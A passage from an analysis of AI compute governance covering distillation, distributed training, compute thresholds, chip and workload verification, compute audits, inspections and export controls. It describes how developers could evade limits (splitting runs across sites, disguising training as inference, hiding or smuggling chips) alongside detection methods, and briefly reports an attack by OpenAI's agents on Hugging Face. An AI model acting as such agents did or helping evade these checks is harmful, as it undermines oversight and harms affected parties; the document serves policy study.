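Scher doubts that running costs would stop many criminals, citing research in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that costs do matter for the hardest work models can do now. Barnett sees a possible safeguard if a model becomes dangerous only after a very large amount of reasoning, because people could run it that way only on big clusters, which inspectors would already be watching under MIRI's plan.

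Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the new model more capable than one would expect from its reported training compute. The developer normally reports only the compute used to train the new model, although much of its ability comes from the larger run that trained the stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute.

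Distillation should worry a regulator with a reporting threshold more than one with a worldwide ban. Under a reporting law, leading companies keep training stronger models, and other developers can copy them with training runs too small to report. MIRI's ban would leave only existing models to copy. Scher measured how quickly other developers caught up while the frontier was moving quickly, so a rate of 60-fold probably overstates how fast MIRI's limit would become outdated.

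### Training across many sites

Distributing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP across fifty buildings doesn't change its total compute, but a regulator who watches for very large sites may not notice it. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish a developer who links several of its own clusters from a project that pools computers contributed by a community. They expect both approaches to make runs harder to detect and shut down, and to help developers structure their hardware to stay below legal thresholds.

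In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before sending the changes to the others. If the sites exchange changes every 24 steps, total traffic falls 24-fold. The sites still have to wait for each other, so one broken machine could delay them all.

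*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which sites don't have to wait for one another. Each site sends a different piece of its model at every step, and a central program merges whatever arrives in time. The method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that can also drop failed chips. Models trained with the two methods did about equally well on tests. One experiment mixed two generations of chips without reducing model quality.

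These were still small models, with at most 9 billion parameters. The largest run by compute used 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb it took

6 × 5 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 3 × 10²² FLOP,

about a ten-thousandth of a frontier run in 2026.

A project open to anyone with suitable chips went further in March 2026. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. They called it the largest collaborative run of its kind to date. By the same rule, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half of MIRI's limit on training. Software scored each participant's contributions to catch people who copied others or sent useless work.

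The participants trained separately for 30 steps at a time, then sent only one in every 64 numbers, heavily rounded. Those settings imply uploads of about 2 gigabytes, each taking less than three minutes at 100 megabits a second. MIRI's draft automatically treats chips at different sites as one cluster if their connection is faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is 250 times that upload speed. Below that threshold, inspectors would have to discover that the chips share a workload.

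Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so MIRI's rules would have required them all to register. With seven B200s each, they would have been just below the limit.

Clark observes in *ImportAI 449* that the finished model was about as good as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The model scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a broad knowledge test and lower on several tests of common sense, after training on a little over half as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues caution that the data and methods also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spreading out the training. The project also had fewer participants than planned at one stage, and the team had to extend the training schedule.

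A frontier run in 2026 takes about 600 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so volunteers cannot yet use distributed training to catch up with the leading companies. A determined, well-funded group is a greater concern. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 16 H100s performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so about 500 such clusters, costing roughly $250 million, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if they lost no efficiency. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, then after two years the group would need only five clusters, costing $2.5 million, to train an equally capable model.

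### Were compute thresholds a mistake?

Researchers already disagreed in 2024 about using training compute as a sign of danger. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Heim and Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter.

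The evidence since then supports Hooker on fixed compute thresholds. Anthropic advanced the frontier with models below 10²⁶ FLOP, reinforcement learning changed what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute, and the yearly rate of improvement is uncertain by a factor of about twenty. A legislature that sets a threshold today cannot know what kind of model it will cover in three years.

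Heim and Koessler's defence of training compute thresholds has held up better for choosing which companies to regulate than for choosing which models. The developers with the most capable models still have enormous amounts of compute, and the largest training run without a big data centre produced a model comparable to one from 2023. A threshold can still identify those developers, provided each of them trains at least one model above it. Once a threshold has identified a company, the regulator should ask about all of its models, including those trained with less compute.

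A compute threshold must be more reliable when it sets a ban than when it serves as a filter. If a filter misses a model, officials may still learn about it from the developer's other reports. A legal limit is meant only to prevent dangerous models from being trained, so it fails if one can be trained below it.

### Which losses a government could undo

Barnett describes four ways a limit on training can weaken. Advances in distributed training and failed restrictions on research would be difficult to reverse. Continued algorithmic progress and new approaches to AI, including longer reasoning, would be almost impossible to reverse.

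The grades make sense, because governments still have some ways to counter distributed training but can't make researchers forget a published method. They could reduce the size of cluster that people may own without registering it, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might disguise it. Barnett also expects these problems to worsen each other. In the example of the 500 clusters, a better method reduces the number of hidden sites that an illegal run would need.

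Someone who expects a government to eventually want a ban therefore has a reason to slow the spread of methods now. That reason is much weaker if the government wants only reports, because it can lower its threshold as methods improve and loses little if it does so late.

### Four ways to repair a threshold

| Repair | Main cost | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | covers more small, harmless projects | when a dangerous run fits on hardware nobody can monitor |
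| Count post-training and inference | little for training; monitoring of customers for inference | when a small amount of either adds a dangerous ability |
| Limit the memory of unmonitored clusters | more owners have to register | when dangerous models fit within the limit |
| Restrict research | lost knowledge and freedom | when AI can do the research, or progress comes from data |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest fix, but each step down brings in universities and small companies that could hardly afford a lawyer. Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP implies about $700,000 for 10²⁴ and $7,000 for 10²². A law could lower the threshold automatically, but legislators would have to guess how fast the compute needed for a given capability will fall. If the law assumed a threefold fall each year and the real fall was tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after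 three years. The regulator would do better to require developers to report the compute and standard test scores of every model, then repeat Scher's calculation each year with the reported figures.

A compute threshold that keeps falling eventually reaches a level that governments cannot enforce. *Is a pause enforceable?* raises the possibility that every policy has such a breakdown point. If that point is a cluster of 16 H100s running for three months, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would reach it in about seven years if the compute required fell threefold a year, and in less than two if it fell sixtyfold a year.

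Developers can easily count the compute used for reinforcement learning, because they already know how much they used, and New York's law requires them to. But in the example above, adding it raised the total by only a tenth, while the model's reasoning improved as if the total had risen tenfold. A regulator could correct for this by giving that compute more weight, if it could find out how much more. Inference compute is harder to count, because most of it is used after release, on behalf of customers. Caputo lists it among the inputs that governments could monitor. They could do so fairly easily at large data centres, but a user with a small cluster could let a downloaded model reason for as long as necessary.

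In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit to its proposed definition of a monitored cluster, after a simulation showed that the old rule left a loophole for distributed training. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) would require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, this nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends limits on both memory and computing speed.

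The memory limit would also prevent seven B300s from running Kimi K3 unmonitored, but most other leading open models need only about one terabyte and would still fit under it. Training a model takes more memory than running it, but developers can avoid some of that need by moving data off the chips whenever it is not in use, as the Covenant-72B software already did. The limit will therefore become less effective as models shrink and this kind of software improves.

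Only restrictions on research would slow the decay. If they reduced the yearly improvement in training efficiency from tenfold to threefold, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would stay above a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for about four years instead of two. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. But if Ho is right that most of the gains come from better data, a ban on new algorithms would not affect the main source of progress. Governments would also have to restrict the companies that prepare training data and the use of existing models to write it.

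## Whether chips, workloads and research can be verified

Any limit on AI development depends on finding out who is breaking it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into four questions. Did the developer do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the same data centres do anything else? Does anyone have a large data centre that inspectors don't know about? Inspectors need to answer all four well, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever one they answer worst.

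Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own to answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it would work | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | chips sign a record of what they ran | basic features exist; a complete, secure record is only proposed |
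| Network taps | devices record data passing between chips | proposed, with outline designs |
| Analogue sensors | meters compare power use with the declared work | prototypes, tested on single chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations confidentially | exist in other fields; could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | inspectors look for inconsistencies | exist in other fields; could start soon |
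| National intelligence | agencies spy on each other's projects | exists |

### Finding large data centres

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, and the largest concentrations of it are easy to detect. The 99 AI sites in Epoch AI's database average about 200 megawatts each, including cooling. Companies also often disclose details about their sites. According to State of AI's *Compute Index*, Oracle delivered at least 131,000 chips to its site in Abilene, Texas, between June and August 2026, and the site's target is 450,000.

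Only a few companies use compute on this scale to develop frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Some of them rent most of their chips, so inspectors would need the cloud providers' records too.

Smaller sites are harder to find. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6.4 megawatts before cooling, no more than many factories use. In 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform

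5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is 16 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

Satellites can photograph such a building and measure its heat, but Baker and colleagues treat the images only as a supplement, because a government could hide the site. But hiding it creates other risks for the government. For example, few companies have experience building data centres under water, and their employees might talk.

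Supply records cover chips wherever they are. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that the United States and China require the main chip producers to hand over production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the total with declared compute, then use satellite images and electricity data as an extra check.

The records would have to be very accurate. If they missed 1 per cent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, the missing 150,000 could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than a typical frontier training run of 2026. At a single site, those chips would need about 190 megawatts, and satellites would probably detect them. Spread across thirty separate buildings, they would be much harder to find but also harder to use together.

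Epoch AI already estimates who owns the world's AI chips from sales figures, company earnings and press reports. These informal estimates are good enough to identify the main owners, but not to prove that a few thousand chips are missing. Governments could track chips more precisely by requiring companies to hand over sales invoices.

### Tracking chips after they leave the factory

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. If an owner has diverted a fraction f of its chips, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is about

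1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a country with one million chips.

| Chips diverted | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 16 | 170,000 |

Sampling can therefore enforce a rule about thousands of chips with relatively few inspections, but it would take many more to enforce MIRI's 16-chip limit on undeclared clusters. The calculation assumes that an owner cannot show inspectors the same chip twice. Baker and colleagues suggest using video cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers to prevent this. Chips sold before tracking begins are a bigger problem, because inspectors would have to reconstruct their history, including any smuggling.

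A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server would send it a random number, the chip would sign the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server would time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. This method could show whether a chip is in Texas or Shenzhen, but not which of two neighbouring warehouses it is in.

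The check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on another machine, so it depends on the chip's security features. Those features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in a group of Intel and AMD security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

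Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, states will probably be able to get around verification that relies on the AI chips themselves. They see more promise in separate devices that engineers could design purely for security and add to existing chips.

### Telling training from inference

If a rule limits training but not inference, inspectors at a known data centre need to tell whether its chips are training models or running inference.

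Training leaves a recognisable pattern in a chip's power use. Chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and each round ends with an optimiser update, the step that changes the model's weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 in 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models new to it.

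The researchers then altered the training programs in four ways to make them look like inference. The strengthened detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four disguises, without any earlier examples of the disguise being tested. This partly answers an objection in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reported 95 per cent accuracy for an earlier method but noted that nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who was trying to deceive it.

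Inspectors can sometimes monitor chips without adding meters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that uses readings Nvidia's chips already provide, so it doesn't slow them down. An inspector would still have to trust that the readings had not been falsified.

False alarms are a serious problem when detecting AI training from a datacentre's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on five kinds of work that do not train a model but have a power pattern like that of training. All three rules labelled all five as training in at least 97 per cent of simulated recordings. Two of the rules also missed one unusual kind of real training about half the time.

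Even a small error rate produces many false alarms at a large site. Suppose inspectors check each of 100,000 chips once a day, and 100 are secretly being used for training. If the detector flags 97 per cent of those chips and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 3,100 alarms a day, of which only 97 will be real. Repeating the measurements would remove random errors, but a harmless program that resembles training would set off the alarm every time.

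### Confirming that only declared work is running

Distinguishing training from inference isn't enough to verify compliance with most rules. A cap on research compute, for example, also covers inference by AI agents doing research, so inspectors need to know which model is running and for what purpose.

One way to find out is to repeat some of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes the following procedure:

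- Devices on the data centre's network record a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
- Inspectors later choose some moments at random, and the developer has to supply the data for those moments.
- Computers in a sealed facility check that the data matches the hashes and run the work again.
- The inspectors receive only a report in a format that both sides have agreed.

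The developer has to commit itself before it knows what the inspectors will choose, so it can't invent a convincing record afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for the recording device, but much work remains to turn it into equipment that could monitor all the traffic in a frontier data centre. Baker and colleagues think the strongest version would require companies to redesign some of the hardware around their AI chips.

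Auditors can check a developer's work by repeating it, but the same model can give slightly different numbers each time. If auditors accept approximate matches, a developer could hide other work within the margin. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that widely used software gives identical results if the auditor reproduces the original conditions. Auditors could therefore demand an exact match without slowing down the developer's models.

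Sensors could then help detect work that the developer did not declare. If the declared jobs would need only 80 per cent of the electricity the chips used, something else probably used the rest. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a prototype of this kind of check, tested on an Nvidia H200 NVL.

Confirming that a data centre runs only inference is easier than confirming that its training stays within a limit. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that the easier check could support a complete pause on training, while the harder one would allow some training to continue. MIRI's agreement needs the harder check, because it permits approved runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

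None of this technology is ready for a treaty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, expects that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart. If that is right, the tools mainly affect how much a treaty would cost, and two governments that were frightened enough could sign one without them.

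### How an auditor would check a compute report

A verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) is a company's report of how it divides its compute. Lifland splits the audit of a VCAD into checking that the compute the auditor can see matches the report and checking that there is no compute the auditor can't see.

The auditor would start with the total. Suppose a company has the equivalent of one million H100s and reports every two weeks, the interval Larsen and Dean suggest. It then has

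1,000,000 × 24 × 14 = 336 million chip-hours

to account for. If its logs show 310 million hours of work and it declares another 23.5 million as idle, 2.5 million are missing, equivalent to about 7,400 chips running for the whole fortnight. The figure of one million would have to come from purchase records, rental contracts and site visits, not from the logs. The auditor could check the idle chips against electricity use, since chips that are really idle draw much less power.

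Next the auditor would check whether the company had put jobs in the right category. The log for a research job would include its code and data, any AI agents it started, and the agent that launched it, if there was one. Larsen and Dean would also have the company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it says do not advance capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 per cent of that compute really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project would appear in the sample is

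1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

If the true figure were 2 per cent, the chance would be only about 45 per cent. The auditor also has to recognise the project as capabilities research, which may be difficult.

Finally, the auditor would look for compute outside the logs, such as research that another company does on the developer's behalf. Larsen and Dean worry most about outside compute and wrongly classified research, because both can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They want companies to state in each report that they are doing neither, and to publish the reports where false statements carry penalties, for example in financial disclosures.

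Larsen and Dean estimate that auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. The estimate assumes that companies adopt safeguards beyond the basic logging and outside audit, which they do not think would be robust enough alone. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

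An error of 6 per cent could be minor or serious, depending on the rule. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company with a 15 per cent cap on research could actually use 21 per cent. That would still be far below the 64 per cent in Larsen and Dean's example of an uncapped company, so the cap would slow research. But 6 per cent of a million H100s is 60,000 chips, which in 90 days could perform

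60,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is more than most Claude models of 2026 took to train, so an audit this accurate could support a cap on research but not a ban on training frontier models.

Auditors also need the time and money to read the logs. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, it had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI to read them, at a cost of about $400,000, and could not be sure that the AI's account was accurate. OpenAI paid for the AI credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). A regular audit of a whole company would be a much bigger job, and auditors could hardly be independent if they relied on the company's models and money.

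*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for many more auditors, credible oversight of them and clear rules on liability. It also proposes standard assurance levels, so that readers know what an audit can and cannot establish. Stan reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

### Verifying limits on research

Researchers can develop ideas without a data centre, so inspectors could learn more about research from the people who do it than from the hardware, as long as enough people are involved. The technical paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and the one on Google's first Gemini models listed 1,254. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 per cent.

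A government could keep the group small, choose loyal people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and employees, so that asking for one does not attract attention. Employees could also see some of their employer's declarations, so that they could report false ones. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would help too. For domestic rules, Lifland and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, if the penalties were harsh.

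AI that does research weakens this layer, because fewer people need to know about a violation. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would then also know about the violation.

AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", a much more intrusive method. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff and have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of compute use. Most of these companies already collect such data. Inspectors could begin with the jobs that use the most compute and have AI agents search the rest for signs of forbidden research.

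This could probably catch a large programme of automated research at a declared company. It would be much less effective against a few people working elsewhere on a small cluster, and MIRI's proposed ban also covers their work. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect developers who split up their work to avoid the rules. But a group that owned its chips would not need a cloud provider.

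### Secrets, surveillance and power

Inspectors with this much access could take a company's most valuable secrets. AI Frontiers argues that whole-lab inspection would change little, because AI companies already leak information through departing staff, spies and hackers. This argument is weaker for an agreement like MIRI's, which is meant to slow the spread of methods, because whole-lab inspection would show each country the other's newest methods.

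Baker and colleagues prefer to allow the tests and restrict what information leaves the site. In their "trusted cluster", the inspecting state supplies and secures the computers while the inspected state controls the building. The inspected state searches people as they leave, blocks electronic signals and limits how much data comes out, perhaps to a pass or fail result. Some of this already exists in a milder form. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features built into chips.

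Sensors could themselves be spying devices, so the two states would agree on a simple, public design. Each would take apart a random sample of the devices to confirm that the other had added nothing to them.

Military sites are a particular problem, because an enemy could use a list of a country's largest data centres to choose targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and a government could protect its data centres with deterrence and physical defences. If a treaty exempted military sites altogether, they would be the obvious place to break it. Sealed testing would let inspectors check a military model without learning how the armed forces use it, though a government might still refuse to admit them.

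The danger of surveillance depends mostly on how many chips someone must have before the rules apply. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to thousands of chips, partly to avoid intruding on small businesses and ordinary computer users, who lose that protection as the threshold falls. They would also restrict interviews to an agreed list of subjects, and they advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

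Some forms of verification would also concentrate power. A chip that stops working without regular approval is easy to police, but whoever grants the approval can shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone cuts off a chip. Alternatively, the inspecting state could see each approval without being able to block it.

### The US–Soviet precedent and a trial for AI

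Rival powers have accepted intrusive inspection before. According to AI Frontiers, American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. Host-country escorts stayed with them throughout, which reduced the opportunities for spying.

Checking AI research is harder than counting warheads. An inspector can count warheads without learning how they work, but often has to examine a training program to know whether it breaks the rules. The governments that signed nuclear arms treaties also controlled their own weapons, while private companies own most of the AI data centres in the United States.

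A closer precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two sides could argue about real measurements before either had to depend on them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping arms-control agreements progress.

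The United States and China could run a similar trial at one data centre in each country. The host would mix permitted work with work it tried to conceal, and the visitors would report what they found. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at a site with 30,000 H100s, the visitors would have to notice a forbidden run within about 23 hours. To enforce a cap on research compute, they could take weeks, but they would have to measure research's share of compute to within a few percentage points.

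The host should also spend part of the trial obeying every rule, to show how often harmless faults set off an alarm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a treaty would collapse if inspectors treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation, but would deter nobody if a cheat could blame a malfunction. The two countries would need to agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ended in a finding of either error or malice. The host could test secrecy by running a model whose theft it could accept and inviting the visitors to try to steal it.

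To test whether inspectors would find a hidden site, each government could conceal a known number of chips on its own territory and challenge the other to find them. Visits to declared sites cannot test this. If the searchers missed 5,000 H100s, neither government could rely on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cluster of that size would exceed it in six days.

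## Monitoring precursors inside a regime and denying them outside it

Inspectors can work only in countries that let them in, so a treaty needs a way to deal with states that stay out. Several proposals would let members hold a precursor, such as a large cluster of AI chips, under supervision and deny it to non-members. Denial makes up for the missing inspections and gives outsiders a reason to join, but it also gives them a reason to make their own chips in uninspected factories.

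### Three versions of the rule

The first article of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows only members to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members keep their large clusters at declared sites under inspection, and the treaty's agency can slow the connections between chips or cap their speed, which makes it easier to tell permitted inference from forbidden training.

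Non-members could lose access to other chips as well as AI chips. Members would need the agency's authorisation to sell them any non-AI chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Manufacturers introduced the 28-nanometre process around 2011, so the rule covers the processors in most phones and laptops. If the agency often refused, non-members could run short of ordinary electronics.

Even members would not automatically get chip-making equipment. The agency would first consider whether the buyer might pass it on or leave the treaty. That caution makes sense because chips go out of date within a few years, while a factory would let a former member keep making new ones.

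Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a milder version, the Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would set standards for how governments regulate frontier training and check whether governments meet them. Only countries that met the standards could import large quantities of the newest AI chips. A country could regain access at any time by complying.

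Belfield thinks a small group of countries could start the agreement, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries would begin with a registry of chips, which would need reports from only six companies. They would then add audits and security features inside the chips, and only after that withhold chips from outsiders. Fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are the newest AI chips, so the agreement would spare ordinary electronics. Outsiders could not prepare by stockpiling, since the chips soon become obsolete.

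A 2025 plan for middle powers, countries too weak to compete in a race to superintelligence but likely to suffer from its outcome, assumes that neither the United States nor China will cooperate at first. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.

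The middle powers would agree in advance on escalating penalties. As an outsider's AI research became more dangerous, they would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The population condition is harder to meet. A fifth of the world's people is about 1.6 billion. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than a quarter of world GDP but only about 760 million people. India alone could make up the difference. Without it, the coalition would need many poorer countries that have little stake in the chip industry.

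| | Treaty draft | Secure Chips Agreement | Middle-powers plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members may hold | large clusters at monitored sites | large numbers of the newest chips, if their rules meet the standards | AI development within verified limits |
| What outsiders lose | AI chips and chip-making equipment, perhaps other advanced chips | large quantities of the newest AI chips | AI hardware, AI software and sales of AI services to members |
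| Who has to start it | major governments | the few countries that supply chips and equipment | states with 20% of world GDP and population |
| Heaviest penalty | military action | no chip imports | economic isolation, and force in extreme cases |

### What the nuclear and chemical treaties achieved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the model for Belfield's agreement. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty also restricts members' exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with the safeguards.

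Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The annotations to the draft AI treaty accept that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but they compare a single outsider with a superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange. On that view, four failures in half a century would be too many, though that would be a good record for a government that only wanted to slow the spread of dangerous models.

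Denial also weakened over time. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their export rules, although India had neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor given up its weapons. A large country outside a regime can wait until the members want to trade with it.

North Korea kept its nuclear facilities when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft AI treaty tries to prevent a repeat by requiring 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. That state might refuse, and the remaining members would then have to rely on penalties.

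The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts trade more finely because industry needs many of the chemicals it covers. Members may not supply non-members with Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. Since 2000, they have not been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members either, although these have some commercial uses. They may sell non-members Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, if the buyer's government certifies that the purpose is peaceful.

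The convention has 193 members, and only a handful of states, including Egypt and North Korea, have not joined. The trade rules gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join, but most members had joined before the Schedule 2 ban took effect, so the ban cannot explain much of the membership. Membership also did not guarantee compliance. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

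Most uses of AI chips are harmless, so the chips resemble the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 more than they resemble nerve agents. That would favour separate rules for different quantities and kinds of chips. Such rules would be closer to Belfield's approach than to the treaty draft's presumption against all AI chip sales to non-members.

### Selling chips, renting them out or refusing both

A regime can sell chips to outsiders, rent them out from data centres it can supervise, or refuse both.

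| | What the regime learns | What the outsider can do | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | who bought the chips, but little about their later use | train and run models at home for years | less demand for home-made chips; some resale |
| Renting | who the customer is, how many chips it uses and when | train a model and take the weights home | moves work home if access looks unreliable |
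| Refusing | very little | use smuggled or home-made chips | invests in rival factories; may retaliate |

The United States now combines monitoring, limits and denial in its controls on chip exports to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American customers, and an American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places. The presumption of denial still applies to faster chips.

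Most of these checks take place before the sale and are limited by what officials know about the buyer. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

Until November, Chinese companies were largely free to rent advanced chips. They already needed a licence to receive such chips anywhere in the world, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May, but many American legislators complained that they could still use them through the cloud. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and others.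 US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million on an official scale of chip performance. An H100 scores 15,840 on that scale, so the threshold is

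12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s.

At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would pass the treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days but would need about 31 years for a frontier run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold therefore does not affect small customers. However, a company could keep each of several unconnected data centres below it, because officials count data centres together only if they are linked to work as one.

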